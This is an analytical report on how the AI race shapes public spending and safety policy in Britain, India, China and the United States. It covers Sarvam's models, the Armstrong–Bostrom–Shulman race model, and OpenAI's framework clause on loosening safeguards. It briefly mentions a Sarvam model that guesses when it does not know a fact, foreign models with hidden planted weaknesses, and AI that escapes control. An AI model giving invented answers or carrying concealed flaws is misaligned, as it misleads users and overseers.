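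The British government spends more on AI than its neighbours do. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion of British public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $454 million in 2024, compared with $505 million in Germany over the whole period. The American government committed $20.4 billion, about 13 times the British figure, though that total also includes grants. The United States is therefore much less dominant in public AI spending than in private investment.

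In June 2025 the British government promised another £2 billion for AI, and it plans to increase public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030. Its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about a quarter of what Liang claimed for DeepSeek, and Google DeepMind had about 290 times Isambard's capacity at the end of 2025. Twenty Isambards would have only 7% of that, so the plan suits university research but is too small for a frontier model.

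### Testing models instead of building them

Britain's most distinctive public investment is the AI Security Institute, which tests other organisations' models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in large AI models. Within months the taskforce had turned to safety, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in 2025, and by then had about £66 million ($88 million) a year.

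That budget would have been far too small to build a frontier model. Even MiniMax spent more on research compute alone. Testing a model costs far less, because the developer has already paid for the training. A single institute can test models from many companies and compare them. Few governments could have run the hacking tests of Kimi K3 that the institute carried out with CAISI.

Evaluation gives Britain knowledge and some influence over safety, but not its own supply of models. The institute can download and test open-weight models freely, but needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model before release. If an American company stopped cooperating or withdrew its service from Britain, the institute's expertise would not replace the lost model. Still, Britain has become one of the leading countries in testing AI by spending £66 million a year. The same money spent on training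 would probably have produced a model that few people had reason to use.

### Where Google DeepMind belongs

Whether Britain has a frontier developer depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an American research group. The combined laboratory, which develops the Gemini models, still has its headquarters in London. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 in November 2026, 13 points above China's best model in early December, so Britain is ahead of China if the laboratory counts as British.

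Whether the laboratory counts as British or American depends on what is being measured. Much of it is British in terms of talent, because it trains researchers in London who pay British taxes and sometimes found British companies, as Silver did. But Google owns the models and the chips and decides who may use them, so the laboratory is American if the measure is national control.

Funding statistics are a poor measure of Google DeepMind. Its budget is internal company spending, so it appears in neither the British nor the American total for private investment. Google's known AI spending of $16.8 billion in 2025 was nearly three times all private AI investment in Britain, although much of it went to staff and computers elsewhere. By contrast, KPMG counts Isomorphic Labs' funding round as British, although the company grew out of DeepMind and has the same American parent, Alphabet. Stanford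 HAI credits Britain with 229 AI models up to 2025, more than any other European country, but any such count depends on which country DeepMind's models are assigned to.

DeepMind's history also supports the view that frontier research needs a great deal of money. It had outstanding researchers before its sale to Google, but it ran at a loss for years afterwards, and according to its 2019 accounts, a Google company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it might have found other investors, as OpenAI later did, but they would probably have been American too.

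### The IndiaAI Mission's money and chips

India's government has chosen to pay for models directly. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees over five years, according to Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. A crore is ten million, so at 87 rupees to the dollar this is about $1.2 billion. Actual spending has been much slower, as Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows from budget documents:

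| Financial year | Original budget | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | | 19 crore spent ($2 million) |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 crore | 800 crore, revised estimate ($92 million) |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 crore | 1,000 crore ($115 million) |

If the government spends this year's budget in full, it will have used about $209 million, or 18% of the plan, after three of the five years. Reflection AI will pay SpaceX that much for six weeks of computing.

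The mission's main activity is subsidising chips. Private companies supply them at agreed prices, and researchers, start-ups and public bodies apply through a government website. The pool passed 34,000 chips in May 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and Sahdev puts it at more than 38,000 in August 2026. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, found that users had been allocated 22,754 chips by November 2025. With a 40% subsidy, the cheapest chips cost about 70 rupees ($0.80) an hour, whereas international cloud companies charged $3.67 to $4.10 for an Nvidia A100. The government covers the full computing cost for companies that train foundation models (general models that others can adapt), according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to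 Start-ups*.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites a count by the news site ThePrint of all approvals up to 8 October 2026. Foundation-model developers received 1,058 of the 1,275 crore rupees in committed subsidies, or 83%, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%.

At the mission's prices of about 116 to 150 rupees an hour, the 1,058 crore pays for roughly 70 to 91 million chip-hours for India's developers, or 8,000 to 10,000 chips running for a year. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so they have enough for some serious experiments. But they have to share it, and together they have about half as many chips as Liang claimed for DeepSeek.

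### Sarvam's results

The Indian government had chosen 20 model proposals to support by August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The largest grant, 988 crore rupees ($112 million), went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering university IIT Bombay, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. The best-known developer is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that raised $300 million in 2026 in a round led by the Indian technology company HCLTech. The round valued it at $1.5 billion, about a sixtieth of DeepSeek's valuation. The government is to receive 1% to 2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

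Sarvam trained two open-weight models from scratch in India, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one uses about 10 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for V3, its pretraining took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of V3's. It also benefited from published Chinese research, since it uses the compressed attention memory that DeepSeek introduced.

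Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) compared both with open-weight models of similar size in April:

| Model | Country of developer | Size class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | about 100 billion | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | about 100 billion | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | about 100 billion | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | about 100 billion | 18 |
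| GLM-4.7-Flash | China | about 30 billion | 30 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | about 30 billion | 22 |
| Sarvam 30B | India | about 30 billion | 12 |

The Sarvam models score lower than even small Chinese models. GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b were both about eight months old by then, and Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, scored 52. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sarvam because its models use fewer parameters per token than the others, which makes them cheaper to run.

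Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the company's 14 tests, many of them in mathematics. Artificial Analysis found large weaknesses in other areas. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks on a hard test of using a computer's command line, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to guess when it didn't know a fact. However, it scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on Artificial Analysis's combined measure of agent tasks.

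The strongest claim for Sarvam concerns Indian languages. The company translated 110 English questions into 22 languages, in both local and Latin scripts, and asked Google's Gemini 3 to judge pairs of answers. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average. This is weak evidence because Sarvam designed the test and another AI model judged it, and translated English questions may differ from what Indian users ask. A more solid advantage is that Sarvam's models split Indian words into fewer tokens than other open-weight models do, so the same text takes less computing to process.

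Later Indian releases have mostly had narrower aims. In early November 2026 Soket AI and ZenteiQ released EKA-1, Dhr 2B and Dhr 5B, which can run without an internet connection, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) and webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026). Chariot-1, released on 26 November, includes a language model and a speech generator for Indian languages, as Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. Models like these may be useful to hospitals, schools or the armed forces even if they are far behind the frontier.

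### American data centres in India

American companies have promised far more money for computing in India than the Indian government has. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure and Amazon announced more than $35 billion by 2030, according to Stanford HAI. Google announced $15 billion over five years in October 2025, mainly for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam. Microsoft's pledge alone is about 15 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Amazon's total includes its logistics business, so adding the three pledges together would overstate AI investment. All three still have years to run, so in late 2026 they are better evidence of the companies' plans than of computing capacity in India.

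Foreign-owned data centres raise the same problem as Google DeepMind. They bring construction work and let Indian companies process data within the country, but the owner decides which customers get the chips. Indian developers gain little if that capacity serves American companies. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that even the mission's own suppliers are likely to offer capacity to global firms. Britain is in a similar position, since Microsoft alone promised it $30 billion in 2025. Counting data centres by location therefore overstates how much computing either country controls.

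### What China has that the totals miss

The most important difference is that China has large technology companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, and hardly any of this spending counts as private investment. They also develop models, invest in start-ups and rent computing to them. Britain has no company of this kind, unless one counts Google. India's biggest technology companies mainly sell software services to foreign clients. HCLTech's $150 million investment in Sarvam is small compared with Tencent's 20 billion yuan for DeepSeek.

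State support differs almost as much. Chinese guidance funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023, about 150 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Most of the Chinese money probably did not go to language models, but it helped pay for an industry that employs engineers and buys AI products. Stanford HAI counts 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China and two in all of South Asia, but the count does not adjust for their size.

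Chinese developers also have a partly protected home market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, whereas a British or Indian start-up has to compete with ChatGPT from its first day. Protection gives local companies users and revenue while they improve, though it doesn't produce good models on its own.

A shortage of engineers is a less convincing explanation for India's position. Many of the leading AI researchers in America are Indian, and Stanford HAI finds that India is changing from a net exporter of top AI specialists to a net importer. Britain has some of the world's best researchers at Google DeepMind. Both countries lack a domestic employer that can give a large team tens of thousands of chips for several years. DeepSeek had that kind of backing from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer.

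### National models or adapted ones

In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to foreign models, and the argument over India's strategy intensified. Its new service, Token Factory, runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemma alongside Sarvam 105B, all on chips in India (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). That same week Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned that relying on foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Critics asked why a company with state support was selling Chinese models. The government denied any misuse of its subsidies, and Sarvam said the service ran on privately funded chips, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

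Supporters of national models worry most about losing access to foreign ones. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a closed model, and its government can order it to do so. US chip rules have changed repeatedly since 2022, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that India's government may ask the defence and aerospace industries to prefer Indian models for such reasons. Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the defence ministry in October.

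Open-weight models weaken this argument, because nobody can withdraw a copy that an Indian company has already downloaded, and the copy can run without an internet connection. But it will become outdated, and Chinese developers could stop publishing new models. A foreign developer might also have trained political bias or hidden weaknesses into the model. A country that adapts foreign models therefore needs people who can test them thoroughly, which makes Britain's spending on evaluation more valuable.

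Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training a frontier model. By the estimate given earlier, a frontier training run costs more than the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, while improving an open-weight model to match the previous frontier costs about a fortieth as much as that run. The adapted model's performance depends heavily on the starting model. Sarvam M, which Sarvam built on a small French model, scored only 8 on Artificial Analysis's index, lower than either model the company later trained from scratch. A developer starting from GLM-4.7-Flash would have begun with a score of 30.

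Training from scratch may still be worthwhile as practice. Sarvam says it has shown that its methods work and will use them on much larger models. DeepSeek also needed more than a year of work on earlier models before V3. But Sarvam would need far more computing power to follow the same path, and the mission's slow spending makes that unlikely for now.

Sahdev argues that the government should spend less on chips, which become cheaper anyway, and more on collecting data in Indian languages. The argument is persuasive because such data would improve both national and adapted models, and foreign companies have less reason to collect it. Patel and Han's results on training data also support it, at least for small models. Cheaper chips don't make frontier models affordable, though, since the leading companies keep buying more chips. For most uses, India would probably get better results by adapting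 the strongest open-weight models and training its own mainly for speech, local languages and military work.

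## How the race shapes government policy on safety

A country that leads in AI can use part of its lead for safety, by giving its developers time to test their models, or it can try to extend the lead. American officials have mostly argued for extending it. Chinese and British officials talk more about common safety rules, though both governments also want their own AI industries to grow. A simple mathematical model helps explain when a lead allows a country to be more cautious.

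### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

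Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can finish first only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most about s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The rival will overtake only if

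s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety level as far as Δ/e without giving the rival a reason to cut corners. Since total safety is 1, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.6, two different leads give these results:

| Lead | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Value to rival of overtaking | Value to rival of letting the leader win |
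|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two columns are equal, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader with the smaller lead chose a safety level of 0.8, the rival could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, compared with 0.32 for letting the leader win. The leader would therefore lose the race by being more cautious, and the winning AI would be no safer.

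This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give without showing much of their working. The derivation assumes that the leader sets its safety level first and the rival then responds. If both teams choose at the same time, a range of safety levels can be stable, from 0.3 to 0.5 with the smaller lead and from 0.6 to 1 with the larger one, and the formula gives the safest level in each range.

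The paper also has formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, they give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.3 | Two teams, enmity 0.6 | Five teams, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 17% | 67% |
| Only its own | 49% | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 27% | 48% | 72% |

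Teams are safest when they don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Developers can't return to that ignorance, since they constantly test their own models. But at these levels of enmity, teams that know everyone's capability take fewer risks than teams that know only their own. Public comparisons such as CAISI's may therefore reduce risk-taking, although with two teams this benefit disappears when enmity reaches 1.

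The model makes the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. It also assumes that the teams can't negotiate and that they all consider a disaster equally bad. Real developers release new models every few months and can learn from each other's accidents, and a follower's model can do harm too. There is also no way to convert a seven-month lead into a number on the model's scale, so the model is useful for estimating the direction of an effect but not its size.

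### Two readings of a lead

On one reading, American investment improves safety. If it pays for chips and experiments that extend the American lead, American developers can be more careful. In the example, doubling the lead eliminated the risk.

The other reading depends on what the leader believes. A leader that is ahead by 0.6 but thinks it is ahead by only 0.3 will choose a safety level of 0.5. A leader that wrongly assumes its rival's enmity is 1 will choose 0.6. If a government decides after every gain that its lead is still too small, no amount of investment will make its developers more careful. This mistake is easy to make, because estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by months and neither government can see everything in the other country's laboratories.

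The formula also divides the lead by enmity, so halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.3, total safety is possible if enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Such diplomacy costs far less than data centres, though it may be harder to achieve.

Politicians talk about a country's lead, but the teams in this race are mostly companies. In late 2026 Anthropic was 3 points ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index and 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model. If Anthropic slows down alone, its margin is only the 3 points over OpenAI. If a law requires the same precautions of every American company, none of them loses ground to another, and the margin is the 18 points over China. Under the race model, a leading country therefore has a reason to regulate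 its own developers, but most American politicians who invoke the race do so to argue against regulation.

### The race argument in American policy

Trump made competition with China the basis of his AI policy as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. He cancelled Biden's order on AI safety that month, and in July he released his AI Action Plan along with orders on data centres, exports and government purchasing. According to the government website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the plan describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its reasoning is that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most in wealth and security.

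Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* but quotes many of its supporters at length. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and said authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

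The venture investor David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, applied the argument to DeepSeek. A week after R1 came out, he wrote that the model showed how competitive the race would be, and that Trump had been right to cancel the earlier order. He said the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would accept similar limits, which he thought it obviously would not.

The White House asked companies for their views before it wrote the Action Plan, and they replied in similar terms. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. It argued that differing state laws could weaken America's position. Google asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also supported American dominance and wanted fewer obstacles to using AI quickly, but it asked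 that the government be able to test powerful models at short notice. The administration had already declared dominance its aim, so the companies had every reason to present their requests as ways to help America win.

Many Democrats accept the race too, but they argue that well-designed safeguards can support American leadership. Abiri notes that President Biden also insisted on America leading China.

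The main fight has been over state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed it on 1 July. Texas, which Republicans control, had passed its own AI law in June. In September California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Stanford HAI reports that in December Trump signed an order intended to limit state laws in the name of "global AI dominance". An order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to block them.

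In June 2026 Washington moved a little toward oversight. An executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

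Pressure grew in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger. On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. He praised their "self-policing" and promised never to "stifle" AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The leaders of six large technology companies signed the accord (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Vance again preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An executive order issued the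 same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

Trump was just as firm about China. After a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States would not put on the "brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His officials were more flexible. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI.

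Sacks opposed restraint in January 2025 because DeepSeek was close behind, and Trump opposed it in September 2026 because China was far behind. If both a small lead and a large one are reasons not to slow down, then no lead will ever be used to make time for safety, as the second reading of the model predicts. These are two different people's views, and someone could consistently hold both by arguing that a small lead is dangerous and a large one is worth protecting. But a policy based on the size of the lead should include some idea of how large a lead would be enough to justify slowing down, and neither man gave one.

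### Does the American lead last?

Abiri calls giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer despite the risks of hurrying.

Abiri's most important objection is to the claim that the lead will last. Supporters expect it to last because rivals can't afford the data centres or buy the chips, and because customers find it hard to switch from models built into their software. Abiri cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models. On the Arena website, the gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over 2024, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on a test of general knowledge and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test. During this time, American private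 investment was more than eleven times China's.

A lead in AI is hard to keep, partly because AI quickly gets cheaper. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Developers also published the weights of about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023, which lets others use them. Abiri concludes that countries that weaken safety rules to get ahead would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

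Percentage gaps like these exaggerate how far China has caught up. Still, the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI estimates is closer to Abiri's description of the US lead than to the lasting dominance in the Action Plan.

The best reply is that American companies can stay ahead even if each advantage is temporary, because they have usually released a better model by the time Chinese developers match the last one. That lead could be valuable if defenders use the months before a rival has the same model to fix vulnerable software. It could be even more valuable if AI systems take over most AI research, because a small lead might then grow.

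Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if a one-year lead brought decisive benefits, but doubts that it would. Racing might give adversaries the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. The predicted harms are more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

The reply gives good reasons to want a lead but weaker reasons to avoid regulation. Repairing software before a powerful model becomes public means delaying its release, which uses some of the lead for safety. If a small lead could soon become a decisive one, the leader also has more to lose from a model that its own developers don't understand. The race argument against regulation therefore depends heavily on how much time regulation takes.

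### What regulation costs

The 30-day review in the June 2026 order would delay each American release by about a month, cutting a seven-month lead among released models to about six months. The delay wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because developers can train their next model while officials test the current one. The lead among unreleased models in the companies' laboratories would hardly change. A rule that made developers wait before training a model would shorten the lead more.

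Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, drawing mainly on examples from industries other than AI. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the investment figure covers only firms that finished the tests, and these may have been stronger to begin with. The survey of institutional investors that Abiri presents as early evidence about AI rules was actually about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

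Another example supports the other side. After American drug regulators got more money and fixed deadlines, their median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, but even a 9.9-month review would last longer than the average American lead in AI. Abiri also admits that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks over $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. Heavy AI rules could similarly harm start-ups more than they harm Google.

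Europe, which Cruz holds up as a warning, is a poor test of how much harm AI rules do. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri cites, attributes Europe's weakness in technology more to divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration rules and inflexible labour markets than to digital regulation. That fits the evidence from Britain and India, where the shortage of large domestic investors was a more obvious handicap than safety rules.

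California's SB 53 offers a more direct test. China's lag in late 2026 was probably close to its average before SB 53 became law, so the law hasn't caused any obvious loss of the US lead. But it requires disclosure and doesn't stop a company from training or releasing anything, so this is weak evidence about the effects of stricter rules.

Investors seem to expect regulation to cost them money. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) treats the fall as a response to the election. Doubts about the AI boom had been growing for other reasons, so the election explains only part of the fall. Share prices measure expected profits, and a rule could make American developers less profitable without helping Chinese ones catch up.

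### China's rules at home and proposals abroad

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, years before the United States came close to a national law, so Sacks was wrong to suggest that China would obviously not regulate its own developers. Companies must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". In March 2025 regulators finalised rules that require labels on AI-generated content.

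Competition probably influenced China's 2023 AI rules. The draft would have required every service to get a licence in advance and produce only accurate content. The final version dropped the general licence and the accuracy requirement, and covered only services offered to the public. Abiri reports that Reuters called it "far less onerous" than the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. But no language model could have met the accuracy requirement, so officials might well have dropped it even without competition from the US.

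The remaining rules still caused delays. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for its assessment, although most leading models later passed within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Baidu's delay refutes the idea that Chinese AI is unregulated, as Abiri argues. It also weakens the claim that oversight does little to slow developers, since six months is nearly as long as the American lead over China.

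China's rules mainly restrict what a model may generate, so they reflect the Communist Party's wish to control information more than concern about losing control of AI. Xi has spoken of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", but in the same speech he urged officials to master advanced chips and core software. Outsiders find it hard to judge how Beijing weighs these risks against technical progress, because its officials don't debate draft rules in public.

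Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of cooperation. Its premier, Li Qiang, announced a 13-point plan for global AI governance in July 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan, according to Stanford HAI. In November 2026, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But China insists that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes any agreement that might hold back its own progress.

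China has selfish reasons to want cooperation. Shared limits usually constrain the leader more than the follower, and proposing them makes Beijing look responsible to governments that also use its open-weight models. In the race model, a team that expects to lose is better off if the winner is careful, because a disaster hurts both. China could therefore sincerely want safer American AI while trying its best to catch up.

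American officials have similar doubts about Chinese promises, and each government sees the other as the obstacle to a common approach, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). This mistrust affects which agreements they can sign. The Bletchley Declaration, which both countries joined at a 2023 summit in Britain, firmly committed them only to meeting again.

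### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to get a stronger agreement on AI. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

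The compact has four principles. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These standards matter more than the principles, because a government could accept the principles without changing anything.

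Burnham's reasons concerned the dangers of AI and had little to do with beating another country. The institute had briefed him on growing risks, and he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also cited a recent cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits, whose speed suggested the attackers had used AI. Britain's budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than seven times the institute's earlier annual budget, though the institute will get only part of the money.

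Competition has had more influence on what Britain does at home. Abiri reports that ministers had already delayed an AI bill, partly because they feared it would drive investment away. Burnham's government also wants international agreement before a national law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under a common standard, developers couldn't escape the rules by leaving Britain. But if the US refuses to join, waiting for agreement could leave Britain without an AI law.

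New evidence of danger and a different prime minister are more likely than self-interest to explain why Britain now calls for restraint. Britain does find this easier than the United States does. It would lose less from a slower race because its only frontier developer belongs to an American company, and it depends on other countries to make their models safe. But its stake in frontier AI was just as limited in February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries supported in Paris.

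### Competition and other causes

Politicians can mention China to win support for something they want anyway, so their speeches are weak evidence of why they act. A better test is whether they would probably have made the same choice without a rival.

Of Trump's policies, his refusal to govern AI jointly with Xi comes closest to depending on the race, because it presupposes a rival and he justifies it by citing America's lead. The race's role in his refusal to regulate AI at home is less clear. In the same remarks to reporters, he compared fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax. Someone who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to take precautions, whatever China does. His administration also relaxed chip export controls in January 2026, which a government that put the race above everything else probably wouldn't have done.

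The campaign against state laws also has a commercial motive. Companies that sell across the country would prefer one set of rules to fifty even if China had no AI industry. They also have growing access to lawmakers. Stanford HAI counts 102 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017, and industry's share rose from 13% to 37%. Congress therefore often hears about the race from people who would profit from lighter rules, though this doesn't prove that companies bought influence, since committees need technical advice.

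Fear of losing the lead to China did not rule out every precaution. In June 2026, a government order asked for 30 days for testing, even though Chinese models were catching up. The order came two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and concern about what such models could do may have prompted it.

The new Congress in January 2027 will provide a better test of whether the race or party politics has more influence on safety policy. Klaassen and colleagues expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, but think Democratic control could bring a national standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. If Congress passes strict rules while the gap with China stays about the same, party politics probably mattered more than the race. But Trump can veto such a law, so its failure would not show that Congress had accepted the race argument.

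## How the race shapes companies' safety commitments

American law does little to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, so frontier developers are limited mainly by their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in theirs what they might do if a rival takes fewer precautions.

### What the frameworks allow if rivals are careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability, one of which is helping people make biological or chemical weapons. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully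 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause soon drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025). The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the first careless release creates a 5% chance of a severe attack, and each later one adds half a percentage point. Each follower could fairly call its own addition small, but ten such additions would double the risk. The last condition helps more, because it stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its most careless rival.

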